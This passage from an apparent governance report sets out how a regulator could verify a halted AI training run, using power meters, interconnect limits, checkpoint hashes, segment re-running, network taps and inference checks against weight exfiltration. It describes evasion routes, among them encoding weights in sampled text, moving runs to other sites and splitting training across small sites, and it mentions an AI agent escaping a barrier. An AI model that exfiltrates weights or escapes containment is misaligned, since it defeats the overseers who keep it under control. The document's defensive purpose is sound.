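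The classifier wrongly labeled other work as training 3.06% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,200 of the 40,000 serving accelerators in any half-minute. A regulator can raise the threshold or wait for repeated alarms, but it should not treat one reading as proof of a violation.

These readings suit a cloud provider monitoring its customers, since customers normally control only their own software. At the example site, the operator is also the developer and could send the regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that the method would then need chips that protect and sign their readings.

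#### Limits on the internal network

A regulator can also make large-scale training impractical at a site that keeps serving customers, by capping the data rate between machines. Copies of a model in training have to exchange large amounts of data, while copies that serve customers can work independently. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, ran both kinds of work on two linked machines with two accelerators each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the machines, roughly 100,000 times as much as serving, which sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They suggest a cap of 1 megabyte a second.

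The cap would need exceptions, because loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeds it. Image generation came close, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimate that 72 accelerators serving a large language model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, so the regulator should base the limit on each site's traffic.

Training methods that communicate rarely are the main threat to this approach. One of them, DiLoCo, cut traffic in the test from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take about 28 hours to send under the proposed cap. The evidence is promising, but it comes from four accelerators, not 40,000, and the prototype relies on the operator to install the monitoring software.

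### Whether the declared run has stopped

The regulator can record where a training run stopped by having the operator compute a hash of the latest checkpoint. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. The regulator can keep the hash without learning anything useful about the model, and when the run resumes, the operator has to start from a checkpoint with the same hash.

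This prevents the operator from secretly training for a week and then putting the improved model back into the official run. An inspector can re-run parts of the recorded training to show that the checkpoint itself came from the declared training. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme designed for scientific research, divides a run into short segments and records the data used and the model's state before and after each one. The trainer commits to hashes of these records before learning which segments the checker will choose. The checker then repeats the chosen segments and compares the results.

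Random sampling works well against large frauds. If 5% of the segments are false, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false segment. A single false segment would probably be missed, so the inspector should always include the segments just before and after a stop.

Other schemes tie the records together. *OVIG* (2026) lets checkers repeat intervals of the training run and anchors those intervals to the declared first and last checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), each signed record links to the previous one, so a checker can test whether a finished model came from its declared run.

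An inspector could need many accelerators to repeat even a short segment of a frontier model's computation. The halted site has plenty, but using them would mean relying on the operator's machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists data centers that both sides trust among the things governments would need to start building early.

Re-running also cannot detect work the operator did not declare, but signed logs from the chips could. Yonadav Shavit proposed on-chip logging in 2023, and newer designs are more detailed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes certificates based on what the operator declares when it loads a job, including whether the job is training or serving and where in memory the model and data will be. Chips would also check that the others in their cluster follow the same rules, so that an operator could not mix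 in unmonitored ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds reports of how much computation a job used and where each chip is.

An operator has a strong incentive to tamper with a chip used to monitor it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a second processor and erasing the signing key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant readings and trustworthy monitoring software this approach needs did not yet exist. Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust a complex chip, since arms-control researchers have been trying for three decades to build electronics that both sides accept. A national regulator, however, could choose a supplier it trusts.

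A license written in 2026 should not depend on signed chip logs, but its annex could leave room to add them when suitable chips are on sale.

### Runs that continue elsewhere

An operator with another site ready can move a halted training run there in an afternoon. Frontier developers already train across several locations, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. The other site may already hold a recent checkpoint as a backup, in which case the operator doesn't need to transfer anything from the halted site.

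If no copy exists elsewhere, the regulator can watch for one leaving the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose installing devices called network taps on every data connection between a site and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic, and an auditor can later require the operator to produce the data behind any hash. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the upfront cost of boundary taps is less than 0.01% of the data center's upfront cost. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the site would be harder. Boundary taps also can't detect a disk that somebody carries out, which is one reason to control who enters and leaves.

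A site that keeps serving customers could hide pieces of a model in its answers. Language models choose each word partly at random, and a dishonest operator could use those choices as a code. If the server has to use random numbers fixed in advance, an auditor can repeat a request and check that the answer matches. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates that such checks would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. A follow-up, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), describes a test that can check every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set level. The test missed some very slow leaks, which could still carry a password but would take far too long to move a checkpoint during a short halt.

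#### Finding the other site

The regulator can check the load and job records of any licensed site. A large unlicensed site is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee with companies' announcements and found inconsistencies. Satellite images can show a building and some of the activity around it, but not which model is being trained there. If the site is abroad, the regulator may have no right to enter it.

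An operator could instead spread the training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the strongest skeptical position in the literature and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the cost, assuming each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s and an ordinary internet connection. With up to 740 days to train, 34 such sites could reach 10²⁵ operations using hardware that costs $31 million. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. These figures come from a simulator that extrapolates well beyond any published experiment.

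Hidden sites of this kind would be little use during a short halt. The $31 million network would take 740 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, or about 1.4 × 10²² a day. In two weeks it would complete only 0.2% of a run of 10²⁶ operations, and finishing the last 5% would take about a year. Small sites are a serious problem for a ban lasting years, but an operator evading a two-week halt would need another large site.

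Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, because each small site could manage with less bandwidth than an average American home. Chip registries, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections look more promising. Bandwidth limits are much more practical inside a licensed building. In the same simulator, cutting each site's connection from 100 megabits a second to 10 raises the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a slightly stricter cap of 8 megabits a second.

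None of these methods can rule out that a copy is training somewhere. The regulator can make a hidden copy less useful by requiring a complete training record for any model the operator later deploys at a licensed site. An operator could still learn from a secret run without ever showing the regulator the model, and perhaps only an employee could expose that.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

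Developers object, fairly, that monitoring could reveal how their models work, especially if the probes are sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed the structure and weights of models, and even users' text. The regulator can reduce the risk by measuring no more finely than it has to. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector worked almost as well with one reading in 256, and a meter for the whole site needs only a few readings a second.

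Customers may fear that inspectors will read their conversations. Power readings and chip counters contain no text, but re-running an answer requires the text of the customer's request. In Cankaya's design, the original data never leave the site. The regulator receives hashes and picks some at random, and separate computers that both sides trust repeat the work behind them in a sealed room. Only a result in an agreed form comes out, such as confirmation that the hashes match.

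The monitoring equipment might also give an attacker a way in. To reduce this risk, Cankaya proposes using very simple devices and one-way optical links, and giving the operator a copy of everything the equipment sends out. These precautions are sensible, but Cankaya describes the draft's analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped and asks security experts to find mistakes. A commenter in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* recommends starting with checks on serving and after-the-fact audits of models until training checks are ready. A compute regulator could follow that order, and try the taps at one site before requiring them everywhere.

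Honest operators will also sometimes fail a check, because a software error or a single corrupted bit can cause a hash mismatch, just as cheating can. Treating every mismatch as a violation would punish innocent operators, but the regulator shouldn't accept every explanation either, because cheats would offer one too. The license should give the operator a short time to explain and then let an inspector look at the original records on site.

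### The verification clause

The clause for the example site relies mainly on meters, inspection, network limits and hashes. It uses pattern detection and classifiers only to decide where to look, because neither has been proved at a site this large. The 1.5-megawatt limit and the inspection after 14 days come from the table above, using the halved times. The regulator should not rely on power data when an agent has escaped, so clause 6 then requires an early inspection whatever the meters show.

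Clause 6 lets the operator restart quickly after a false alarm, but after an escape the operator should have to show that the repair works. OpenAI's repair in July failed, so somebody other than the repair team should try to break through the new barrier before the restart. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

> Clause 6. (a) The operator shall meter the accelerator racks separately from other equipment, including any power they draw from generators and batteries. The meters shall take at least five readings a second, average each over no more than half a second, and send them directly to the regulator. The regulator shall seal the meters.
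>
> (b) Within one hour of stopping a run, the operator shall give the auditor a hash of its latest checkpoint and a list of every copy and its location. Nobody may copy or move the checkpoint during the stop without the regulator's consent.
>
> (c) When clause 3 requires the operator to power down accelerators, their racks may draw no more than 1% of their normal load, which is 1.5 megawatts for the whole site. If they stay off for more than 14 days, the regulator shall inspect them and seal the breakers.
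>
> (d) If all training must stop while the site serves customers, the operator shall list the accelerators that are serving and switch off any that have no permitted work. It shall keep traffic between groups of serving machines below the limit in the annex and log each time it loads a model. The auditor shall re-run a random sample of responses every day.
>
> (e) The operator shall keep a list of every site where it owns or rents accelerators and let the regulator check that none of them continues the run. Any other licensed site that hosts part of the run shall stop that part and confirm the stop in the same way.
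>
> (f) Before restarting, the operator shall record evidence that the trigger has ended or was false, the complete meter readings for the stop, and a checkpoint that matches the hash. It may then restart without waiting for the auditor to review the record, unless clause 3 requires the regulator's permission.
>
> (g) If an agent escapes, or weights are opened, copied or moved without authorization, the regulator shall inspect the site within 24 hours. It may permit a restart only after people who did not carry out the repair have tried to defeat the repaired barrier and failed.
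>
> (h) Before anyone uses the finished model, the regulator may re-run 60 randomly chosen segments of its training, and also the segments immediately before and after each stop.
>
> (i) If readings are missing for more than ten minutes during a stop, or a check suggests forbidden training, the operator has four hours to explain. If it cannot, it shall power down the accelerators concerned until an inspector has examined them. The regulator may enter at any time. A failed check is not in itself a violation.
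>
> (j) Model weights, training data and customer data shall stay on the site during these checks. The regulator and the auditor may take away only meter readings, traffic totals, hashes, logs without customer content, and the results of checks.
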